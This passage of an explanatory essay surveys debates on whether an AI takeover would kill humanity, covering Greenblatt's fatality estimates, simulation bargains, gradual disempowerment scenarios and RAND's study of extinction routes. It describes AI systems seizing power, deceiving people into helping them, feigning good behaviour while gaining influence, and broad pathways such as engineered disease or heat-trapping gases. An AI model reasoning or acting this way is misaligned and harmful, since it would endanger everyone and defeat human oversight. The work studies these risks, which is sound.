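|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Suppose two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for themselves. Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both end up with the same food, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45. This is an example of Ricardo's law of comparative advantage.

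The law shows that trading can be better than not trading, but not that trading is better than theft. In this example, trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's fields would save it two hours, and Sylvania couldn't resist, a selfish Freedonia would seize them. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. *Its Favorite Things*, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If machines could do every job better with the same land and energy, people's labour would not protect them.

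An AI might still preserve humans if it expected to meet alien civilisations that might pay for them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store and sell records of people's brains, but he adds that people who ask why an AI would kill them usually aren't thinking of an alien zoo. A buyer might also prefer frozen copies to living people, so even a profitable trade might not keep anyone alive.

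### An AI that doesn't know who is watching

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) argues that a misaligned AI might spare humanity in case it is being tested in a simulation. Matolcsi proposes that any civilisation that succeeds in aligning AI should later run many convincing simulations of societies that are about to build it. If a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world and leaves the people in peace, the civilisation running the simulation would give it ten real planets. An AI that harms them would get at most a server to run on. An AI that had just taken over the real Earth couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations.

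Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a probability *p* that it is being tested. If sparing people gains it ten planets in a test and loses it one planet in reality, its average gain is 10*p* planets and its average loss is 1 − *p*. It should spare people if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* only has to exceed 1/11, or about 9%. If just one test in ten offered the reward, *p* would have to exceed 50%.

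The AI would also have to commit to sparing people before it became smart enough to tell a simulation from reality. Matolcsi expects it to see the advantage of committing that early.

Soares's main objection, as Matolcsi reports it, is that successful civilisations may be too rare to provide the resources needed. If humanity's survival depended on winning 75 coin flips in a row, it would survive in only about one in 4 × 10²² versions of the world. The survivors would have too few resources to buy even a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi replies that nobody can be so sure that humanity will fail, and that its chances may have been much better 200 years ago.

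A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised a problem that also affects Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. The problem is that different possible gods might want different things. Simulators might likewise reward an AI for freezing people or experimenting on them, and the AI would have to guess which kind of simulator was more common.

Matolcsi's calculation shows that even a selfish AI could have a reason to spare people, but that reason depends on the AI taking seriously a promise that nobody can yet keep. Matolcsi says that this is not a sure defence and that a takeover could be deadly before any bargain took effect.

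### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt made numerical estimates based on these considerations, although he called the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

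Greenblatt agrees with Soares that AIs with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive, either because they cared or because someone else would compensate them. He allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, might be racing one another, or might never act on it, as human organisations rarely act on their least important goals. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.

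After adjusting for other possibilities, such as AIs that care a lot about people, he reaches the following estimates.

| Reason people die | Estimated harm | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs want to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

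Together, these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, so overall expected deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity. This average covers very different outcomes, including some in which everyone dies and some in which hardly anyone does.

The result depends heavily on the 85% figure. One reader of the notes could not justify a figure above 10% to 15%, arguing that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care about people, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. If the figure is 15%, the chance that a slight motive saves people falls from about 70% to 12%. The reader's argument assumes that alignment mostly succeeds or fails as a whole. But an AI could want power and still have some concern for people, as many human rulers do.

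Greenblatt later guessed that about 60% of his optimism that AIs would have a slight motive to spare humans came from trade and 40% from the AIs' own values. His estimate is therefore less reassuring to anyone who doubts that aliens, simulators or other distant parties would offer AIs something in return for human survival.

### Does slight concern buy anything?

Another criticism is that caring slightly about people doesn't imply spending a small share of one's resources on them. A commenter in the same discussion gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it towards apples.

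Two examples from Greenblatt's readers, taken together, show how an AI that gives some weight to human lives could still let everyone die. Suppose an AI loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up to eight million stars to avoid killing them. But a galaxy of 100 billion stars is worth 100 trillion points. If sparing people meant a delay that put one galaxy out of reach, the AI would let everyone die, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of what it could eventually have.

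Greenblatt replied that he had in mind a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of its resources however rich it was. He thinks people often behave this way, since hardly anyone would kill the inhabitants of a planet to gain an extra galaxy. His critics think a superintelligent AI would probably not share this human habit. An AI that weighed everything by the total number of stars would not be swayed by how small a percentage of its resources it would give up to spare people.

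Other critics think Greenblatt underestimates how many people an AI would kill while taking over. An AI only a little more capable than humanity would have to worry about sabotage, missiles or a rival AI, and could remove these dangers by killing nearly everyone. Greenblatt answers that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI could avoid provoking people by gaining power slowly. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AI kills people only after it has won. But coup leaders usually want people to rule over, and an AI might not. The danger would be greatest when an AI no longer needed people but was not yet strong enough to ignore them, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

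Greenblatt's figures have changed several times. In a comment on Soares's post, he estimated a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction given a takeover. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%. After publishing his notes, he became more pessimistic about industrial expansion and raised his estimate of the chance that it would kill most people to about 35%. These revisions suggest that the 25% figure is rough, and is better read as a rejection of near certainty in either direction.

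### Why survival may still be a catastrophe

Greenblatt doesn't consider survival under AI rule a good outcome, because people would have lost control of their future. An AI that spared people out of slight concern for them might still not preserve the Earth. It could keep them in shelters while it boiled the oceans, or scan their brains and run the copies as software. Greenblatt counts a forced scan as death unless the person would accept it on reflection, but many people would regard any copy as a replacement rather than themselves.

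Yudkowsky and Soares also object to how much humanity would lose even if an AI left it a small reserve. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares such a reserve to a terrarium, and calls the loss of all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe a "cosmic-scale tragedy". Whether it is a tragedy on that scale depends partly on how much it matters that vast numbers of people could otherwise have lived good lives around other stars. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may not think this loss is as bad as everyone's death.

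Such a person could still object to permanent disempowerment, because survivors who disliked how the AI treated them could do nothing about it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that being a happy pet would be better than being dead. Another complained that people who discuss AIs sparing humanity rarely mention the risk of fates worse than death. A reserve could be pleasant or horrible, depending on what the AI cared about.

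Greenblatt and Christiano both think people should try about as hard to prevent an AI takeover whether or not it would probably lead to extinction. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20%. If 25% of takeovers would lead to extinction, the chance of extinction is 5%, and if 90% would, it is 18%. The chance of an existential catastrophe is 20% in both cases, provided any survivors never regain control.

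Shulman thinks the difference matters because the public should hear the truth. He argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compares telling them that they will almost certainly die, if that is false, to climate activists claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He thinks an AI is unlikely to leave people alone with a small part of what they could have had, and he expects nearly every other outcome to involve what most people would call death.

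The difference also affects which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for instance through a pandemic, and that some measures could save lives even if they didn't prevent a takeover. Better defences against disease would do little to stop an AI that gained power by persuasion, but they could keep more people alive until then.

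## Could people die out without any takeover?

People might lose control without a takeover, even if no AI seeks it, because companies, governments and individuals keep choosing machines that serve them better than people do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked. People would slowly lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

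CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hammer company whose chief executive doesn't want to lay anyone off, but has to replace the workers or close once a competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers. One such decision does little harm to humanity, but Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if nearly every employer, army and government office made it.

### From easy measurements to a "production web"

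Paul Christiano made an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether he chose well. Christiano expects AI to make people far better at the first kind of task than the second.

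Institutions would then get better at looking successful. A police force might reduce reported crime by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies while their advisers tricked them into believing that their money was changing the world. People would get richer for a while, so they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this loss of influence "going out with a whimper", but he doesn't say that people die.

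The other half of his essay describes something closer to a takeover. Some AI systems might seek influence for themselves and behave well only while that helped them gain it. During a war or natural disaster, many of them might stop cooperating at the same time.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people couldn't easily reverse mass delegation to AI. Once they had handed the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI system would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

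Andrew Critch added an ending in which people die. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), competing companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and it soon does most of their managers' work. Companies that automate less fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, property and electricity start trading mainly with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

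For a long time this looks like success. The companies give their former workers generous retirement packages and sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen until nobody can survive.

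Critch tells the story three times. In one version software replaces the managers first, in another the engineers, and in the third the banks automate to keep up. All three end the same way because the pressure to produce more is the same in each. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the group arrives whoever is in front. By this analogy, shutting down a single company would not change the outcome.

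The story is weakest in explaining why the companies would destroy what their own shareholders need to live. A company whose AI did what shareholders wanted could automate as fully as its rivals and earn just as much without poisoning its shareholders. Critch avoids this problem by supposing that the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of numbers that developers tuned for productivity. His story therefore depends on misaligned companies, though not on an AI that plans to take over.

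Another possible answer is that each company does a little damage that its shareholders hardly notice, but together the companies do enough to kill people. Governments exist partly to prevent this kind of harm, and Kulveit and colleagues try to explain why governments might stop preventing it.

### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions cannot run without them. Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Shops sell coffee to people because people can pay for it, and most can pay because somebody needs their work.

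| Area | Why it depends on people now | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work and buy most of the goods | AI workers, and trade between automated companies |
| State | Citizens pay taxes, staff the army and the civil service, and mostly obey the law without force | Taxes on AI profits, automated police and armies, AI officials |
| Culture | Ideas spread only if people believe them and pass them on | AI systems that produce, recommend and consume content |

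Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do other work. AI might be able to do that work too. Wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes machines more likely to fill them.

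Governments have educated their citizens and given them rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite oil states as an example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. A government funded by oil doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is a serious exaggeration for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are partly reassuring examples, because their governments provide for most citizens despite giving them little political power. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people could lose their say, but not that they would starve.

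The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how destructive ideologies can become. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would vanish if AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating.

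### Why one loss leads to another

If people lost their wages, they could ask the government to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would help with incomes, but say it would also make people dependent on the state just as the state was becoming less dependent on them. They describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the government. If citizens also asked the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, the government would gain more control over what they could say and read.

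Companies could make matters worse by using their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This could all happen without a conspiracy, as companies lobby against rules that would cost them money, generals buy faster weapons, and lonely people prefer AI companions that are always patient.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people consume 60 of them. If production grows to 10,000 and human consumption only to 120, people are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 60% to 1.2%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even food and shelter in an economy that looks enormously wealthy.

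The second outcome could follow from the first if machines compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might become almost free while food becomes unaffordable. Businesses might also stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on, because meeting machines' needs would be more profitable.

### A machine economy that stops growing food

Critch and Tsimerman base their scenario of unintended killing on this possibility. In it, AI handles most business correspondence by 2026. From 2027, humanoid robots do laundry, accounts and deliveries, and they soon make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures on city streets. People befriend them because they listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2028 or 2029, people are debating whether robots are conscious, partly because some owners train their robots to argue that they are. By then, more and more places are also giving certain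 robots the same legal rights as humans.

In one scenario, fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and people become a minority of voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than farming. There is also more pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years of the worldwide end of farming, most of the remaining people have died of starvation or other side effects.

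Critch and Tsimerman's story depends heavily on people giving robots property and votes, which people could refuse to do. Kulveit and colleagues assume less, because in their account human owners and officials keep their titles while AI makes more and more of the decisions. Critch and Tsimerman also say only that *most* of the remaining people die, so some people with their own land or food might survive.

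### Wheat or solar panels

Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how much a hectare earns from farming or from solar power. A simple calculation shows that comparing the two wouldn't settle the question.

Suppose a hectare of wheat feeds *F* people and costs *C* a year to farm, while solar panels on the same hectare would bring in *S* a year after costs. A landowner who cares only about money will grow wheat if each of those people pays at least

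(*S* + *C*) / *F*

a year for it. Take some invented figures, in which a hectare feeds 10 people, farming it costs $1,000, and solar power would earn $4,000. If wheat sells for $200 per person, the crop brings in $2,000 and the farmer keeps $1,000, a quarter of what solar would pay. Some landowners therefore switch to solar.

As they do so, wheat becomes scarcer and its price rises. At $500 per person, the crop brings in $5,000, wheat pays as well as solar, and the switching stops. It would probably stop earlier, because the new panels would make electricity cheaper. Farms can survive even where solar earns more at today's prices, since people will pay a great deal for food before they go without. Solar panels also need a grid connection and a buyer for the power, and planning rules may keep them off good farmland. They can stand on roofs or in deserts, where wheat won't grow.

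So the fact that competition favours solar on one field doesn't mean that it would remove the demand for food. For people to starve, several things would have to change:

- Machines would have to want so much energy that extra panels no longer made it cheap. If solar earned $400,000 a hectare, each person would have to pay $40,100 a year for wheat.
- People would have to be unable to pay. Someone with an income of $20,000 would starve at that price, but someone whose income had risen a hundredfold along with the price of energy would not.
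- Governments would have to stop protecting the food supply. A law that kept enough land for farming would work however much solar earned, as long as someone enforced it.

Better farming technology could also help. If it let a hectare feed 100 people at the same cost, the price in the extreme case would fall to $4,010.

These protections could all fail together. If automation made people's work worthless, they would lose their wages and, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, much of their influence over governments. The same growth in automation would increase the demand for energy.

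The danger is greatest for people who own nothing. A family with its own field doesn't need to buy wheat, and the field would make them rich if solar power sold at a high price. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, in work that Kulveit and colleagues summarise, considered a future in which competition from AI made necessities unaffordable and people were also too weak to defend their property.

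Money would protect the rich from hunger for much longer than it would protect them from a lack of oxygen caused by pollution. Everyone who owns or runs a polluting company therefore has a personal reason to stop before the air becomes unbreathable.

### Would owners and voters allow it?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by listing powers that people would keep. They could tax these corporations' wealth and give the revenue to workers who had lost their jobs. They could also vote to ban AI from critical sectors, or let an AI corporation grow only after it had proved trustworthy.

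These measures are reasonable, and a society that adopted them early could avoid the starvation scenario entirely. The disagreement is about whether they would last. The token-tax paper recommends that governments pass such taxes while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also support taxes and limits on AI ownership, but expect them to be stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They also expect elections to matter less if politicians rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws.

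People may not need economic value to keep political power. Pensioners no longer work, and governments still spend heavily on them because they vote and younger people care about them. However, pensioners live in countries where other people do the work and staff the police. Nobody knows how governments would behave if no citizens did these jobs.

Owning shares may not be enough to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that capital doesn't keep its owners powerful in a period of rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, though they didn't starve. Their history fits relative disempowerment well, and it suggests that people who own land or capital can remain comfortable long after they lose power.

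Competition might not eliminate generosity quickly, either. Suppose two groups of automated companies double in size every year, but one group gives 1% of its assets to people at each year's end. After 70 years it will be about half the size of the other, since 0.99⁷⁰ is about 0.49. It will have lost influence, but it will have grown so much that its 1% could support far more people than at the start. The land calculation still applies, because a larger gift buys less food if food prices rise faster than the gift grows.

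Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these accounts leave out how people would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas historically people have organised, fought back and changed direction. They may do so early, because they respond to what they expect. For example, a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could cause political upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

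He somewhat overstates the lack of opposition, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation at length. They think protest will become less effective as the state needs people less. But he is right that timing matters. A general strike is a powerful threat while people still run the power stations, so a public that acted early could win protections it couldn't get later. His argument is only partly reassuring, because he also expects serious conflict, and a war over AI could kill many people before any farmland disappeared.

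### Would aligned AI prevent it?

AI systems that did what people wanted might warn everyone well before the food ran out. They could also speak for people who lacked the time or knowledge to take part in politics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents who knew their users' preferences could represent them when governments make laws, but warns against replacing human participation completely. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend AI delegates, so the two sides partly agree.

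They disagree about how much this would achieve, which depends on what "aligned" means. If a company's AI helps it replace its workers and a worker's AI helps her object, both are doing what their users want, but the workers may still be replaced. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough, and that someone also has to work out how to keep whole economies and governments serving people. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this.

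That conclusion is more convincing about people losing influence than about people dying out. People often fail to cooperate when the harm is slow or falls on somebody else. But hardly any owner wants to die, and if each had an honest and very capable adviser, they would know that the air was becoming dangerous and could negotiate a limit. For everyone to die, the owners would have to keep failing to agree while people were already dying, or the AI systems would have to be less aligned than they seemed.

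### Disempowered but alive

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment and extinction as separate outcomes, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A country that depends heavily on AI but could still return to human management would not count as permanently disempowered.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument for extinction is much shorter than their argument for disempowerment. They reason that human flourishing takes substantial resources, and that people could become unable to secure them if they permanently lost influence worldwide. This shows that extinction is possible, but to show that it is likely, they would need to show that almost no person or machine with resources would use a little of them to keep people alive. There is somewhat more reason to expect even slight concern to save people in this scenario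 than after a hostile takeover, because many of the AI systems would still be following human instructions.

Critch is much more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 he saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. The 50% figure is a personal judgement, and the scenario requires automated industries to be able to sustain themselves without human workers.

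### Measuring lost influence

If people lost influence slowly, they would need some way to notice. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and AI's share of the economy, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest measuring how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) also concludes that several measures are needed, because investment, company adoption, robot numbers, electricity use and jobs each reflect a different part of the change.

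A high number on any of these wouldn't prove that people had lost control. A company might let AI make thousands of routine decisions while its directors kept control of the important ones. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, therefore recommends tracking how many humans remain in the groups whose agreement settles a decision. It also recommends that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital, for example, could find out whether its staff can still plan treatments when the AI is off.

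The most direct evidence so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses many real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people are losing an accurate view of the world or control over their own choices. In some conversations, the AI wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the users' values, and the users appeared to follow them word for word. Other users treated the AI as an authority over them. Conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time in data from user feedback, but the researchers could not tell why. The increase might reflect changes in which users chose to send feedback, for instance, or in how people use AI.

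*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically defines disempowerment for a person who relies on an AI adviser. It is the value the person could have achieved without the adviser minus the value they can expect to achieve with it, both measured by the person's original goals. If they could have reached a value of 10 alone and can now expect only 7, their disempowerment is 3. A helpful adviser would make the number negative. The definition uses the original goals because an adviser might also change what a person wants, a problem the paper leaves for later work.

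Both papers study individuals, so neither can detect the collective loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Everyone could get excellent advice from their own AI while governments and employers stopped needing people.

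## How hard would it be to kill every human?

Even a very powerful AI that wanted to kill everyone would need a way to reach people in cities, deserts, mountain valleys and on remote islands. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could end humanity, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all these environments to cause extinction, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

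### RAND's three cases

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

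One convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis. The RAND team tested three, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the findings at length.

| Case | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | There are too few warheads, and people are too spread out |
| Disease | The team could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
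| Deliberate warming with industrial gases | Yes, it is "a true extinction threat" | Someone would have to hide manufacturing on a very large scale |

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight for years. The warheads could not hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Up to three billion would still be alive, and other scientists expect less smoke and a milder famine.

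The team could not say whether extinction by disease was likely. It judged that an AI might be able to cause a pandemic that killed nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

Ordinary climate change did not qualify as an extinction threat, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The study calls this a potential falsification of its own hypothesis, which is much less reassuring than the article's summary that AI would find it "very hard" to get rid of everyone. But the study adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause such warming.

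According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice what it is doing;
4. the ability to survive and keep working without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI that didn't meet all four requirements would fail, though he thinks someone could plausibly build one that did, perhaps unintentionally. Axios lists what today's AI systems would have to get much better at before people could lose control of them, but the list omits the last requirement, the ability to keep running without people. An AI could take control while human workers still ran its power stations, but it could not rely on the power staying on if it killed them all.

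### Counting the survivors

Even a tiny survival rate leaves a lot of people when 8.2 billion are alive to begin with.

| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population. If he is right, humanity might survive even a disaster that killed 99.9999% of people.

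For a disease, the share who die depends on both how many people catch it and how many of those it kills. If it reaches a fraction *r* of the population and kills a fraction *k* of the people it reaches, the number of survivors is

8.2 billion × (1 − *r* × *k*)

Suppose a disease infects 99.9% of people and kills 99.9% of those it infects. About 16 million people would survive, roughly half because they never caught it and half because they recovered. Even if the disease killed everyone who caught it, the roughly eight million people it never reached would still survive.

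Where the survivors live also matters. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, about 820,000 people would be left, but a town of 10,000 would have a single survivor and a city of ten million would have 1,000. Many would be alone, with no way to find one another. If the 820,000 survivors instead lived on islands that the disease never reached, they would still have their families, farms and skills, and a much better chance of recovering.

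Past epidemics have killed a large share of some populations. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases from Europe killed 90% of the Indigenous people of the Americas, but their descendants are alive today. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account in which a natural disease is the main cause of human extinction.

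Natural diseases are an imperfect guide to engineered ones, because an engineered disease could be designed to reach everyone. Experts disagree widely about how likely an engineered disease is to cause human extinction, and no comparable event exists that could settle the question. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of researchers called the chance extremely low, while Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 over the next century.

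An adversary might also use several methods together, as the RAND study acknowledges. If each disaster killed 99% of the people still alive, 8,200 people would be left after three disasters and about 82 after four. This assumes that each disaster strikes the survivors of the last one at random. But people on a remote island might survive both a nuclear war and a pandemic because they are isolated, in which case the second disaster would kill far fewer than 99% of them.

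Survivors could still die out later. The RAND study points out that a small population without a working society would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. A drought that a modern country can survive by importing grain might kill everyone in a village with nobody to trade with. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that disasters can make one another worse, but calls extinction "a very high bar, even for multiple of these threats in combination".

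### Why a cyberattack alone would probably not be enough

A cyberattack can kill people only if the computers it affects control something people need, such as electricity or clean water, or something dangerous, such as weapons. A cyberattack that started a nuclear war, for example, could kill everyone only if nuclear war itself could, and RAND found no plausible way for nuclear war to do that.

An attack on infrastructure could still kill an enormous number of people. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warns that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if their power and food supplies failed. Farms could not feed 8.2 billion people without fuel, fertiliser and transport.

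Around 1800, before electricity grids existed, farmers fed about a billion people. If every grid failed permanently and farming fell back to that level, more than seven billion people could die, leaving about a billion alive. A billion survivors may be optimistic, because most people no longer know how to farm without machines and would not have the animals or tools. If only 1% of that billion survived, ten million people would still be alive.

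Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes more generally that populations differ in how much they depend on infrastructure, and concludes that an AI capable of devastating the world's institutions would need another way to kill all the survivors.

The damage would also have to last. Engineers can disconnect a machine from the internet, reinstall its software or run it by hand. Broken equipment takes longer to replace, especially if the factories that make it have no power either. To make a blackout permanent, the attacker would have to keep preventing repairs worldwide, possibly for years. An AI attacker would need its own supply of electricity during that time.

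### Who would maintain the AI?

Data centres need power, cooling and spare parts, which all depend on human workers. According to the RAND study's disease case, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. That would stop the AI before it had killed the people in communities that isolated themselves. If the machinery ran for three months without people, the AI would have that long to find every remaining group.

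*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people reason about AI risk, describes one speaker's version of this argument. The speaker expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain and reproduce itself without human infrastructure. If civilisation then collapsed, the AI would die out while some humans survived.

This would protect humanity from an AI that attacked too early, though only until robots could replace the workers. It also wouldn't stop an AI from trying. An AI might misjudge how long its power supply would last, or it might be carrying out the orders of someone who wanted humanity dead and didn't care what happened to the AI. Such an attempt could kill billions of people even if some survived.

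In a separate paper on robotics, RAND suggests that a hostile AI could one day take control of millions of robots through a software update. RAND also says that robots will probably do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. Robots like these might be able to search for survivors and do simple repairs. Keeping an AI running for decades is much harder, because chips wear out and making new ones takes a long chain of specialised factories. A large stock of spare chips could delay that problem, perhaps long enough for the AI to finish killing people, but the AI would still need a power source and a way to maintain it.

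### Lasting changes to the environment

An environment that stays uninhabitable threatens even the people a weapon might miss, including those in bunkers once their supplies run out and any children they have. This is why the warming case in the RAND study is more dangerous than its nuclear case, even though a nuclear war would kill faster. But an attacker would need time and a great deal of industry to change the whole planet, so people may notice and intervene.

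Industry could also overheat the planet without releasing any gases, as Sable's factories do in one ending of Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Almost all the energy people use eventually turns into heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight. Our heat is tiny by comparison, and greenhouse gases cause far more warming.

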